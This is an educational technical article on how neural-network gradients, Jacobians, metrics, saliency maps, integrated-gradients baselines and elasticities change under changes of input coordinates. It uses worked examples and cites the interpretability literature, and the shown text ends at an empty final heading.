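# How gradients, Jacobians and curvature of neural networks depend on the choice of coordinates

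## What changes and what stays the same under a change of coordinates

A neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness values of an image, and returns another list, such as a score for each possible label. Much of what researchers report about trained networks comes from the derivatives of this function, which they use to find the pixels that matter most to a classification, to estimate how easily a small disturbance can change an answer, and to pick out directions in the hidden activations, the intermediate values between input and output. These derivatives depend on the coordinates, meaning the units, origin and axes used to write an input or activation as a list of numbers. If someone enters a length in centimetres instead of metres and adjusts the first layer to match, every prediction stays the same, but the derivative with respect to that length falls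 to a hundredth of its old value.

The requirement that results should not depend on an investigator's choice of units or axes dates to the physics of the 1910s, according to Villar, Hogg and colleagues in *Towards fully covariant machine learning* (2023), who observe that most machine learning practice does not take it into account. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) briefly describes the problem for a network's inputs. An invertible preprocessing step, such as standardization (subtracting each feature's mean and dividing by its spread), can change the size of the gradient considerably without changing the function, so the size means little unless the input space is specified.

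In *Same Function, Different Gradients*, Kim (2026) rewrote the weights of trained transformers without changing their predictions, then recomputed the gradient scores that engineers use to decide which attention heads to delete. Across 66 comparisons on language-classification models, the median overlap between the three top-ranked heads before and after was one in three. In the worst case, pruning the same sentiment classifier according to the two rankings gave accuracies of 50.92% and 94.84%. Kim changed the coordinates of the weights but not those of the inputs, so the input gradients stayed the same. Input gradients do change when the input coordinates change, and gradients with respect to activations change when the activation coordinates change.

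### Gradient, Jacobian, Hessian and metric

A wooden plank is enough of an example for most of what follows. Let $x_1$ be its length in metres and $x_2$ its mass in kilograms, and let a very small network, a single linear layer, predict its price in euros:

$$f(x) = 3x_1 + 0.2x_2.$$

The *gradient* $\nabla f$ is the list of partial derivatives of one output, here $(3,\ 0.2)$. For a small displacement $\delta x$, the predicted change in output is $\nabla f^\top \delta x$. A plank half a metre longer and one kilogram heavier costs $3 \cdot 0.5 + 0.2 \cdot 1 = 1.7$ euros more.

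A network with several outputs has one gradient for each, and these form the rows of a matrix, the *Jacobian* $J$. If the plank network also returns the mass as a second output, then

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0.2 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The *Hessian* is the matrix of second derivatives of one output and describes how the gradient varies from place to place. The price has a Hessian of zero because $f$ is linear. The function $x_1^2 + x_1x_2$ has the Hessian $\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$.

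None of these three involves distance. Distance comes from a *metric*, a rule that defines the lengths of small displacements and the angles between them. A metric can be written as a symmetric matrix $G$ with positive eigenvalues, and the length of $\delta x$ is then $\sqrt{\delta x^\top G\, \delta x}$. The usual choice is the identity matrix, $G = I$, which gives Euclidean length. Under this choice, a change of one metre in one coordinate and one kilogram in another has length $\sqrt{2}$, which treats a metre as equal to a kilogram.

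### Relabelling is not retraining

A change of coordinates, or reparameterization, is an invertible relabelling $u = \varphi(x)$ together with an adjustment of the network that keeps every output as it was. The adjusted network is

$$\tilde f(u) = f(\varphi^{-1}(u)).$$

For a linear relabelling $u = Ax + c$ the adjustment fits into the first layer. Where the old layer computed $Wx + b$, the new one computes $WA^{-1}u + (b - WA^{-1}c)$. A nonlinear relabelling needs an extra step in front that applies $\varphi^{-1}$. In a hidden layer the operation is the same. Multiply a unit's activation by ten, divide its outgoing weights by ten, and the later layers compute what they computed before. For the plank, with length in centimetres, $u_1 = 100x_1$ and $u_2 = x_2$, and the compensated network is

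$$\tilde f(u) = 0.03u_1 + 0.2u_2.$$

Villar and colleagues use two terms from physics to distinguish a change of coordinates from other operations. An *alias* transformation changes the description of an object, while an *alibi* transformation changes the object itself, for example by sawing ten centimetres off the plank. Writing 2 metres as 200 centimetres is an alias transformation, as is every change of coordinates in the sense just defined. In their formal version, an encoding maps physical states to lists of numbers, and an invertible map links any two encodings that both record everything relevant about the state.

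Training a new network on re-encoded data is another matter. Nobody compensates the first layer. The weights start at random, and the training procedure generally ends at a different function. Linear regression shows the reason. Wadia, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Whitening and Second Order Optimization Both Make Information in the Dataset Unusable*, write out the solution for gradient descent with infinitesimally small steps on a squared error. The weight on the $i$-th principal component of the data follows

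$$w_i(t) = e^{-\lambda_i t}\,w_i(0) + (1 - e^{-\lambda_i t})\,w_i^\star,$$

where $w_i^\star$ is the optimal weight and $\lambda_i$ measures how much the data vary along that component. Suppose the training prices follow $f$ exactly, and suppose that lengths and masses are centred, uncorrelated and equally spread in metres and kilograms. Start from zero weights and stop halfway, when $1 - e^{-\lambda t} = \tfrac12$. The network trained on metres then computes $1.5x_1 + 0.1x_2$. In centimetres the spread of the first input is a hundred times larger and its $\lambda$ ten thousand times larger, so by the same moment the length weight has fully converged while the mass weight is still halfway. Converted back to metres, that network computes $3x_1 + 0.1x_2$. These are two different functions, and they disagree about prices.

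With unlimited training, both runs would reach $f$. Wadia and colleagues make the same point about whitening, a linear transformation that removes correlations and equalizes the variance in all directions. In least squares with more examples than features, whitening doesn't change the optimum, but it does change the model's predictions if training stops early, as it does for most models in practice.

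They also prove a result for deep networks trained by ordinary or stochastic gradient descent. If the first layer connects to all inputs and its initial weights are drawn from a distribution that favours no direction, the network's predictions depend on the inputs only through the matrix $K = X^\top X$ of inner products between examples, where each column of $X$ is one example. Replacing $X$ by a rotated version $RX$ leaves $K$ unchanged, since $(RX)^\top RX = X^\top X$, so retraining on rotated inputs produces the same distribution of learned functions. Rescaling one feature changes $K$, so this guarantee no longer applies. If there are at least as many features as examples, whitening the training and test inputs together turns $K$ into the identity matrix, and the predictions then carry no information about the true test labels.

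How much feature scaling matters depends on the learning algorithm. *The Impact of Feature Scaling In Machine Learning* (Pinheiro, Oliveira et al., 2025) tested 12 scaling methods with 14 algorithms on 16 datasets. The performance of multilayer perceptrons (plain feedforward networks), logistic regression and support vector machines varied markedly with the scaling method. The performance of random forests and gradient-boosted trees hardly changed, as expected, since decision trees split on feature thresholds, which can be rescaled along with the feature.

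Some procedures for training networks and linear models are also designed to be insensitive to the choice of coordinates. K-FAC, the optimizer introduced in *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* (2015), is invariant to shifts and linear transformations of the input, though exactly so only in the limit of small steps. *Distribution-Specific Hardness of Learning Neural Networks* (2016) proves that if the data is whitened first, any rotation-invariant algorithm makes the same predictions regardless of which invertible matrix was applied to the data beforehand. Ordinary training lacks these invariances, and *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) makes the broader claim that no standard optimizer respects the changes to a transformer's weights that leave its function unchanged.

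If a second network is freshly trained after a re-encoding, its gradients may differ from the first network's because it computes a different function, because it uses different coordinates, or both. We cannot tell which from the gradients alone. Only the compensated network isolates the effect of coordinates.

### The first-order rules

We write $A$ for the Jacobian of the relabelling, the matrix with entries $\partial u_i/\partial x_j$ at the given point. For the plank, $A$ is diagonal with entries 100 and 1. The rules below require $A$ to be invertible, a slightly stronger condition than $\varphi$ being invertible. For example, the map $u = x^3$ is invertible, but its derivative is zero at $x = 0$. In the new coordinate, the function $f(x) = x$ becomes $u^{1/3}$, which has infinite slope at zero.

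Displacements come first. By the definition of a derivative, a small step $\delta x$ becomes

$$\delta u \approx A\,\delta x,$$

so half a metre becomes fifty centimetres.

The rule for gradients follows from the condition that outputs agree, $\tilde f(\varphi(x)) = f(x)$ for all $x$. Differentiating both sides by the chain rule gives $A^\top \nabla\tilde f(u) = \nabla f(x)$, and therefore

$$\nabla\tilde f(u) = A^{-\top}\,\nabla f(x),$$

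where $A^{-\top}$ is the inverse of the transpose. *From Learning to Optimize to Learning Optimization Algorithms* (2024) has the same derivation in three lines. For the plank, the first derivative falls from 3 to 0.03 and the second stays at 0.2. Length was the more influential input by a factor of fifteen, and now mass leads by a factor of almost seven. No predicted price has changed.

Gradients and displacements thus respond in opposite ways, and when one multiplies them together the effects cancel:

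$$\nabla\tilde f^\top\,\delta u = (A^{-\top}\nabla f)^\top A\,\delta x = \nabla f^\top\,\delta x.$$

The sum $0.03 \cdot 50 + 0.2 \cdot 1$ is again 1.7 euros. *Neural Uncertainty Principle* (2026) states this cancellation for inputs and feature layers. *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig, 2023) derives it for weights, but the algebra is the same whatever the coordinates describe.

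Changing units only multiplies each derivative by a conversion factor, but mixing coordinates can change the derivative with respect to a coordinate that is itself unchanged. Suppose a timber merchant records the length $u_1 = x_1$ in metres as before, but replaces the mass by the excess over four kilograms per metre, $u_2 = x_2 - 4x_1$. Substituting $x_2 = u_2 + 4u_1$ gives $\tilde f = 3.8u_1 + 0.2u_2$. The derivative with respect to length has risen from 3 to 3.8, although the length and its unit are the same. This happens because a partial derivative holds the other coordinates fixed, and holding the excess mass fixed while lengthening the plank means adding four kilograms of wood per metre. With $u_2 = x_2 + 20x_1$ as the second coordinate, the derivative with respect to length would be $-1$, so even the sign of a partial derivative depends on the choice of the other coordinates.

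A metric has to assign the same length to the same displacement. If $\delta u^\top \tilde G\,\delta u = \delta x^\top G\,\delta x$ for every $\delta x$, then $A^\top \tilde G A = G$, or

$$\tilde G = A^{-\top} G A^{-1}.$$

A metric whose matrix is the identity in metres and kilograms has the diagonal matrix with entries $0.0001$ and $1$ in centimetres and kilograms. A displacement of one metre and one kilogram becomes $(100, 1)$, and its squared length is still $0.0001 \cdot 10000 + 1 = 2$.

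For the Jacobian of a network there may be a relabelling at both ends. If the outputs also get new labels, and $B$ is the Jacobian of that second relabelling, the chain rule gives

$$\tilde J = B\,J\,A^{-1}.$$

Expressing the price in cents and the length in centimetres changes the row $(3,\ 0.2)$ to $(3,\ 20)$. The two conversions cancel in the first entry, and only the price conversion affects the second. The Hessian transforms like a metric under a linear change of input coordinates, but a nonlinear change adds a term containing the gradient.

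### What survives and what does not

The output for a particular plank is the same in all coordinates. So are the level sets, the sets of inputs that share an output, although their shape can change when plotted. The gradient vanishes at the same points because changing coordinates multiplies it by $A^{-\top}$, which is invertible and therefore sends only zero to zero. The rank of the Jacobian, which counts the independent ways the outputs can respond to first order, does not change when the Jacobian is multiplied by invertible matrices on either side. Null directions are also preserved. If $Jv = 0$, then $(JA^{-1})(Av) = 0$, so the same physical displacement, written in the new coordinates, still has no first-order effect.

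In geometry, a quantity is *invariant* if it has the same value in every coordinate system of a stated class, as the rank does. It is *covariant* if its components change by a fixed rule, so that the different descriptions represent the same object. Null directions and the gradient are covariant. Computing a length or largest entry from a covariant quantity's components without accounting for this rule can give a result that depends on the choice of coordinates.

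The table compares the two descriptions of the plank. Lengths are Euclidean in each description's own coordinates, as they are by default in most software. The singular values in the last row are the factors by which $J$ stretches a set of mutually perpendicular input directions.

| Quantity | Length in metres | Length in centimetres |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a plank of 2 m and 10 kg | 8 euros | 8 euros |
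| Effect of half a metre and one kilogram more | 1.7 euros | 1.7 euros |
| A displacement that leaves the price unchanged | +1 m, −15 kg | +100 cm, −15 kg |
| Rank of the two-output Jacobian | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient of the price | (3, 0.2) | (0.03, 0.2) |
| Euclidean length of that gradient | 3.01 | 0.20 |
| Angle between "1 m and 1 kg more" and "1 m more, 1 kg less" | 90° | 1.1° |
| Singular values of the two-output Jacobian | 3.01 and 1.00 | 1.02 and 0.03 |

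A change of units changes the singular directions as well as the singular values. The input direction with the largest stretch is almost pure length when length is measured in metres, and almost pure mass when it is measured in centimetres. Principal component analysis, a closely related method, finds the directions of greatest variance in a dataset. Villar and colleagues quote the physicist David MacKay, who called it "a dimensionally invalid method" because changing the units of one variable changes all the components. They think this goes too far, because the analysis does exactly what it should if all the features share one unit.

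What changes depends on the kind of coordinate change. A shift of origin leaves $A = I$, so it doesn't change the gradient at corresponding points. A rotation of the axes preserves the gradient's Euclidean length, all angles and the singular values, but it mixes the gradient's entries and so can change any ranking of inputs based on them. Uniform rescaling preserves the ranking and the angles but changes the lengths. Rescaling each input separately can change all of these properties at once, with no bound on the distortion. Dividing an input's unit by $s$ divides its derivative by $s$, so inputs with nonzero derivatives can be ranked in any order by choosing their units. Kim proves the corresponding result for the weights of a transformer's components.

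The agreement in the entry about the half metre and the kilogram is exact under a linear relabelling but only first-order under a nonlinear one. In the nonlinear case, $\delta u = A\,\delta x$ is an approximation, and a straight line in one system is usually a curve in the other. Two people who start in the same direction and each follow a straight line in their own coordinates can therefore end up at different inputs after a long way, even if they agreed about the first small step.

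### Choosing a metric

The table rows that differ between columns all use Euclidean length, and they differ because each column sets $G = I$ in its own units. Kristiadi and colleagues attribute the general problem to notation, since people leave the metric out when it is the identity and then forget to transform it. Writing the metric explicitly and transforming it removes the inconsistency. The length of a gradient under a metric $G$ is $\sqrt{\nabla f^\top G^{-1}\nabla f}$ (the dual norm, which uses the inverse because gradients and displacements transform in opposite ways). If $G = I$ in metres and we convert it to centimetres by the rule above, the squared length in centimetres is $10000 \cdot 0.03^2 + 0.2^2 = 9.04$, the same as $3^2 + 0.2^2$ in metres. Angles and singular values also agree when computed with the transformed metric, though the Jacobian's singular values require a metric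 on the outputs as well.

The word *gradient* has two meanings. In automatic differentiation, it is the list of partial derivatives $\nabla f$. Geometers usually reserve the name for the displacement $G^{-1}\nabla f$, which is the direction of steepest ascent under $G$ and obeys the rule for displacements. When $G = I$, the two lists contain the same numbers, so it is easy to confuse them and apply the wrong rule.

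But transforming a metric consistently does not determine which metric to use. Suppose a second person starts from $G = I$ in centimetres and correctly converts that metric to metres. The length of the price gradient is now 0.20 in both systems, whereas the first person gets 3.01 in both. Both lengths are invariant, but they differ by a factor of fifteen. Kristiadi and colleagues also say that any metric gives invariance if one follows the transformation rules, so invariance cannot be the reason for preferring one. They apply this to the Fisher metric, a popular choice that compares probability distributions, and conclude that its invariance should not be the basis for choosing it.

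Even when all inputs share a unit, the choice of metric remains open. All the pixels of an image have the same unit, yet *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* reports from earlier work that a drift of one to four pixels, which a person would barely notice, can produce a large Euclidean difference. Some metrics come from the network itself, such as the pullback metric, which measures an input displacement by the change it causes in a later layer. Others come from the purpose of the measurement. A buyer whose tape measure is off by a centimetre and whose scales are off by a kilogram should count those two displacements as equal. Mass then matters more, because its error contributes 20 cents and the length error contributes 3. A carpenter who can add a metre as easily as a kilogram should count those as equal, in which case length matters more. Both conclusions hold whatever units are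 used for the calculation.

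## Saliency maps when a constant is added to every input

A saliency map is an image, the same size as the network's input, that shows how much each pixel matters to one output. The simplest kind plots the gradient. Others multiply the gradient by the pixel values or average the gradient over many images. These methods are hard to test because nobody knows the correct map for a trained network. In *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) used a test that doesn't require the correct map. They added a constant to every input, adjusted the network so that its predictions stayed the same, and checked whether the maps changed. The gradient is unaffected by this shift, but several popular methods produced different maps.

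### Two networks for one set of digits

MNIST is a dataset of small images of handwritten digits, white on black. Kindermans, Hooker and their co-authors trained a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLU units on these images, with pixel values from 0 for black to 1 for white. A ReLU passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. They then subtracted 1 from every pixel, so that black became −1 and white became 0. They built a second network for the shifted images without training it, by copying the first network and changing only the biases in the first layer. By the rule for linear relabellings in the previous section, adding a shift $m$ to every input means changing the bias of a first-layer unit with weights $w$ from $b$ to $b - w^\top m$.

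The two networks gave identical outputs for corresponding images, and both had an accuracy of 98.3%. The second network is a copy of the first, adjusted to compensate for the added constant, so any difference between their saliency maps comes from the change of coordinates.

The raw gradient, Guided Backprop and PatternNet each produced identical maps for both networks. Guided Backprop computes something like a gradient but discards negative signals on the way back through each ReLU. PatternNet replaces the weights in the backward pass with patterns estimated from the data. Gradient times input, integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline, and layer-wise relevance propagation each gave different maps for the two networks. SmoothGrad, which averages a map over noisy copies of the image, was only as stable as the method it averaged.

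Kindermans and colleagues proposed *input invariance* as an axiom for saliency methods. It says that re-encoding the input should not change the saliency map if it doesn't change the model's predictions. An older axiom, implementation invariance, requires equal attributions for any two networks that compute the same function. It doesn't cover this case, because the two MNIST networks give different outputs when given the same numbers as input.

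Satisfying input invariance is weak evidence in a method's favour, because a method that returned the same grey rectangle for every network would also satisfy it. Guided Backprop has a milder form of this problem. Peer reviews published by NeurIPS describe an experiment in which its maps stayed very similar even after researchers replaced all of a network's trained weights with random ones. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues that this happens because the backward rules of Guided Backprop and several related methods align the map with the input image.

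### Gradient times input

For a linear model, people often multiply each coefficient by the feature's value to see what contributed to a prediction. *Gradient times input* does the same for a network, using the gradient in place of the coefficients. The map is $\nabla f(x) \odot x$, where $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. After the shift, the gradient is the same but the input is not:

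$$\nabla\tilde f(x+m)\odot(x+m) = \nabla f(x)\odot x + \nabla f(x)\odot m.$$

The map changes by the gradient times the shift. When $m$ is −1 everywhere, the new map is the old one minus the gradient.

A single neuron before its ReLU shows this. Let its weights be $w = (2, -1)$, with no bias, and let the input be $x = (1, 3)$. The output is $2 - 3 = -1$, and the attributions $w_i x_i$ are $(2, -3)$. After a shift by $m = (-1, -1)$, the input is $(0, 2)$, the bias is $-w^\top m = 1$, and the output is still $0 - 2 + 1 = -1$. The attributions are now $(0, -2)$, so the first input's attribution has fallen from 2 to 0. Before the shift, the attributions added up to the output. Now they add up to $-2$, because the bias adds the remaining 1 and isn't attributed to any input.

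Layer-wise relevance propagation works backwards from the output, dividing each neuron's score among its inputs in proportion to $w_i x_i$. In the form Kindermans and colleagues give, the attributions in the example change from $(2, -3)$ to $(0, -1)$. The total is still −1, but all of it now goes to the second input.

Both methods assign a score of zero to any input entry whose value is zero, however large its gradient. These entries are the black background pixels in the first MNIST encoding and the fully white pixels of the digit in the second. Such methods are still in use. *DAVE* (2026), a method for vision transformers, averages an estimate of the network's input-dependent linear map over small changes to the image, then multiplies the result entry by entry with the input. Its map is therefore also blank wherever the encoded input is zero.

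### Putting a chosen picture in the map

The constant can also be a fixed image whose values vary from pixel to pixel, and the first-layer biases of a fully connected network can cancel it just as well. When Kindermans and colleagues added a checkerboard to every input, it appeared in the saliency maps from gradient times input, layer-wise relevance propagation, and integrated gradients with either of the baselines they tried. Of the attribution methods they tested, only PatternAttribution was unaffected, because it computes its reference point from covariances in the data, which don't change when a constant is added.

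They then used the formula for gradient times input in reverse. To obtain a desired map $\hat s$ for one particular image $x$, set

$$m = \frac{\hat s}{\nabla f(x)} - x,$$

dividing entry by entry. In the two-input example, suppose someone wants the attributions to be $(5, 5)$. The shifted input must be $(2.5, -5)$, so $m = (1.5, -8)$, and the bias becomes −11. The output is $5 + 5 - 11 = -1$, the same as ever. The only entries that resist this are those with a gradient of zero, whose attribution stays at zero for any shift.

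They used a hand-drawn cat for $\hat s$ and clipped the shift to between −0.3 and 0.3, because otherwise the map would have shown only the cat. Even after clipping, a cat appeared in the explanation for a digit with every attribution method they tested except PatternAttribution. A person would notice a cat in a map of a digit, but their larger concern is audio and language models, where nobody can check an explanation by looking at it.

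### Moving the baseline with the data

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced *integrated gradients* to fix a different weakness of the gradient. Their example is the function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although the input has clearly raised the output. Their method compares the input $x$ with a chosen baseline $x'$ and averages the gradient along the straight line between them:

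$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x, x') = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha.$$

With the baseline at 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average gradient is ½, so the attribution is $2 \cdot \tfrac12 = 1$, the full change in output. The attributions always add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called *completeness*. In practice, software replaces the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points.

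For a linear neuron with a zero baseline, integrated gradients and gradient times input are the same, so the example above applies to both. But the zero baseline is a black image in the first MNIST encoding and a white image in the second. The two maps that differed in the 2017 experiment therefore explain the difference in score between the digit and two different images, so we should expect them to differ.

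If the comparison is with black, the baseline must be black in both encodings, so $m$ must be added to it too. The difference $(x + m) - (x' + m)$ is still $x - x'$. Each point on the new line is the old point plus $m$, and the adjusted network has the same gradient there as the original network had at the old point. Integrated gradients therefore gives the same attributions for any shift $m$, including the cat. In the two-input example, the baseline moves from $(0, 0)$ to $(-1, -1)$. The input $(0, 2)$ minus the new baseline is $(1, 3)$, and the attributions are again $(2, -3)$.

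This was known before the experiment. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (Sun and Sundararajan, 2011) considers how to divide a change in a function's value among its variables. Its Affine Scale Invariance axiom requires that the answer not depend on a variable's unit or zero point, such as whether a temperature is in Celsius or Fahrenheit. The axiom transforms the start and end points together, and Sun and Sundararajan prove that a class of methods satisfies it. The class includes the Aumann–Shapley method, which uses the same formula as integrated gradients. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) restates the axiom for machine-learning models, again transforming both the input and the baseline.

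The black baseline in the 2017 experiment shows the same thing. Kindermans and colleagues defined it as a uniform image at the lowest pixel value in the dataset, and recomputed that value after shifting the data. Under the uniform shift, this rule gave −1, the new value of black, and the maps agreed. The checkerboard shift turned black into a checkerboard, but the rule still produced a uniform image, which no longer represented black, and the maps disagreed.

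Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, repeated the experiment and moved the zero baseline with the data. The map stayed the same under a uniform shift but changed under a cross-shaped one, and Tan concludes that a network adjusted for a non-uniform shift is effectively a new network. This conflicts with the derivation above, which holds for any $m$. Tan's argument relies on a curve of the network's uncertainty over uniform images. A cross-shaped shift distorts that curve because it turns uniform images into non-uniform ones. The line from baseline to input still exists in the new coordinates, but the curve doesn't cover it. If the computed maps do differ, the most likely cause is that the network was not fully adjusted for the shift. This can easily happen with a convolutional first layer, which usually has one bias per filter for all positions and so cannot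 cancel a shift that varies from pixel to pixel.

Moving the baseline doesn't preserve attributions under every change of coordinates. Affine Scale Invariance covers only changes to one variable at a time, and attributions can change when a new coordinate combines several variables. The plank from the previous section is 2 metres long and weighs 10 kilograms, and its predicted price is 8 euros. With a zero baseline, integrated gradients attributes 6 euros to length and 2 to mass. If the merchant records the excess over four kilograms per metre instead of the mass, length gets 7.6 euros and the excess gets 0.4, although the total is still 8. *Why Groups Matter* (2024) therefore proposes a version of the axiom for groups of features, and proves that for a Shapley-based method, any invertible linear re-encoding within a group leaves the group's total attribution unchanged. A nonlinear re-encoding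 can also change the attributions from integrated gradients, because it bends the straight line along which the method averages gradients.

### Normalizing the data first

Kindermans and colleagues mention that normalizing the data before computing the map also avoids the failures. Subtracting the dataset's mean image from every input removes any fixed shift, because the mean image has shifted by the same amount. The two encodings become the same list of numbers, so every method gives the same map for both. But a zero baseline now represents the mean image, so whoever normalized the data has also chosen the baseline, perhaps without meaning to. Tan worked with MNIST pixels scaled to run from −0.42 to 2.82, where zero is a dark grey, about 13% of the way from black to white.

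Some networks normalize their inputs themselves. *Attributing Preprocessing Invariance in Spectral Foundation Models* (2026) examines models that take spectra (intensities measured at many wavelengths) as input and normalize each one before passing it to the encoder, the trained part of the network. Two common preprocessing steps only shift or scale the spectrum, so the encoder receives identical numbers with or without them. In the standard robustness test, the encoder appears to have learned this invariance, but it comes from the normalization.

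Here too, the map depends on whether one computes it on the raw or the normalized spectrum. Suppose that adding a constant $c$ to every entry of a spectrum doesn't change the output, with no adjustment to the weights. Then the entries of the gradient sum to zero. Gradient times input on the raw spectrum still changes by $c\,\nabla f$, which redistributes attribution among the wavelengths without changing the total. The map computed on the normalized spectrum doesn't change.

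### Which baseline

Only some rules for choosing a baseline move it with the data. For each rule, the table shows whether integrated gradients gives the same map before and after a shift if we reapply the rule to the shifted data. The 2017 experiment supports the first two rows, and the others follow from the algebra.

| Rule for the baseline | Same constant added to every pixel | Checkerboard added |
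|---|---|---|
| Zero in every entry | map changes | map changes |
| Uniform image at the dataset's lowest value | same map | map changes |
| Blurred copy of the input | same map | map changes |
| Mean image of the dataset | same map | same map |
| A particular real example | same map | same map |
| The input with the most uncertain prediction | same map | same map |

The blurred copy fails in the last column because blurring the shifted image also blurs the checkerboard. Three rules pass both tests, but they generally produce different maps, so input invariance is not enough to choose between them.

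The choice of baseline has a large effect. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) evaluated integrated gradients on 500 ImageNet photographs using DiffID, where higher scores are better. The method scored 0.156 with a zero baseline, 0.272 with a mean image and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the input. GIG, a variant that follows a different path, did better with the first two baselines (0.254 and 0.332) and worse with the third (0.288), so a benchmark comparing the two methods could favour either one, depending on its baseline.

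Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has a score near zero and also conveys a complete absence of signal, such as a black image. They add the second condition because a score near zero is easy to obtain. A slightly altered photograph of a microscope can have a score of zero for "elephant", and a map computed from that baseline may contain traces of the microscope. Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, put more weight on the network's response. They hold that a neutral input must lie on the decision boundary, where the network prefers neither class, and they search the boundary for a suitable point for each input. Their experiments use synthetic data, so they don't show whether boundary points of an image classifier would avoid the microscope problem. An advantage of the boundary is that it moves with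 the coordinates, but choosing the closest point on it would require a metric.

In some fields, an input of all zeros has no sensible meaning. Getnet, Tasissa and Dargie (2026), in *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms*, point out that no heart ever produces a signal of zero throughout, and that cardiologists compare a recording with one taken at rest. They use a resting recording as the baseline and shift it in time, hence the "shift" in their title, until it best matches the recording they want to explain. They score each match by the absolute value of an inner product, which depends on where the voltage scale has its zero, so adding a constant to both recordings could change the alignment.

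The mean of the data can be an equally artificial baseline. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) warns that a mean state may never occur in a high-dimensional system, which could be a problem for a model trained only on states that do occur. It also applies integrated gradients, with the mean state as the baseline, to the Lorenz-63 system, a set of three equations whose solutions loop around two lobes. All three variables appear unimportant near the centre, largely because the factor $x_i - x'_i$ in the formula is small for any state close to the baseline. For the same reason, a black baseline assigns no importance to black pixels, even if the object in the picture is black.

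One response is to average over many baselines. Expected Gradients, described in *FRInGe* (2026), draws them from a reference distribution, typically the data. Adding a constant to every input then shifts the baselines by the same amount, so the average doesn't change, but someone still has to choose the distribution. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that no attribution method is free of such assumptions and ask authors to report the reference along with the map. Reporting "all zeros" would not be enough, since that means a black image in one of the MNIST encodings and a white image in the other.

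## Input units, elasticities and other scale-free sensitivities

The pixels in the previous section all shared one unit, but networks for engineering or economics take inputs such as temperatures, masses and incomes, each with its own unit. The unit of each partial derivative is the output's unit divided by the input's. The plank's two derivatives, 3 euros per metre and 0.2 euros per kilogram, have different units, which is why their ranking depended on the unit of length.

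Sharing a unit doesn't always make two inputs' sensitivities comparable. In *Sensitivity analysis of a branching process evolving on a network*, Hautphenne, Krings and colleagues (2018) model the early spread of an influenza-like disease among 114 American cities. Travel and infection rates are both per day, but the average New Yorker flies to Chicago 0.000346 times a day, while an infected New Yorker infects 1.1 people a day. The derivative with respect to the travel rate is the effect per additional flight per person per day, and one such flight would multiply traffic from New York to Chicago almost 3,000-fold. Hautphenne and colleagues therefore compare the effects of proportional changes, and find that the epidemic's growth is more sensitive to transmission within cities than to travel between them.

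### Proportional changes

The *elasticity* of an output $f$ with respect to an input $x_i$ is the percentage change in $f$ per one per cent change in $x_i$:

$$E_i = \frac{x_i}{f}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = \frac{\partial \log f}{\partial \log x_i}.$$

The elasticity of an output with respect to an input is the gradient times the input, divided by the output. Suppose a plank of 2 metres and 10 kilograms costs 8 euros, and the price rises by 3 euros per metre and 0.2 euros per kilogram. The elasticity is then $3 \cdot 2/8 = 0.75$ for length and $0.2 \cdot 10/8 = 0.25$ for mass. One per cent more length is 2 centimetres, which adds 6 cents, or 0.75% of the price. Measuring length in centimetres gives $0.03 \cdot 200/8$, which is still 0.75.

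The logarithmic form doesn't depend on the units of the input because changing them only shifts the origin of the logarithmic coordinates, which doesn't affect the gradient. For example, multiplying $x_i$ by 100 adds $\log 100$ to $\log x_i$. The same is true for the unit of the output.

Like any derivative, an elasticity describes small changes. For larger ones, Hautphenne and colleagues treat it as constant, so that an increase of $r$ per cent in $x_i$ multiplies $f$ by approximately $(1 + r/100)^{E_i}$. This is linear extrapolation in logarithmic coordinates. For a plank 10% longer, it predicts a price increase of 7.4%, while linear extrapolation in metres predicts 7.5%. The second figure is exact only because the price in this example is linear in length.

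### The zero point

An elasticity makes sense only if an input of zero means that there is none of the quantity. The pressure of a gas in a sealed container is proportional to its absolute temperature, $p = cT$, so in kelvin the elasticity is 1 at every temperature. In degrees Celsius, $p = c(t + 273.15)$. The derivative is still $c$, but the elasticity is now

$$\frac{t}{t + 273.15},$$

which at 27 °C is about 0.09. One per cent of 27 °C is roughly a quarter of a degree, whereas one per cent of the same temperature in kelvin is three degrees. In Fahrenheit the elasticity is 0.15. At 0 °C it is zero, and below freezing the Celsius value turns negative, although warming the gas still raises the pressure.

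The output must also have a meaningful zero. A classifier's raw scores (logits) don't have one, because adding the same constant to all of them changes every elasticity but not the predicted probabilities. The elasticity is undefined where $f = 0$ and can be very large nearby, even for inputs of no particular interest.

Standardizing the inputs before training also shifts each input's zero to its mean in the dataset. Elasticities computed on the standardized inputs are therefore not percentage effects of the original quantities. If the network receives $z_i = (x_i - m_i)/s_i$, where $m_i$ and $s_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of $x_i$, the chain rule gives the elasticity with respect to $x_i$ as $\frac{x_i}{s_i f}\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_i}$.

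### Scaling by the spread of the data

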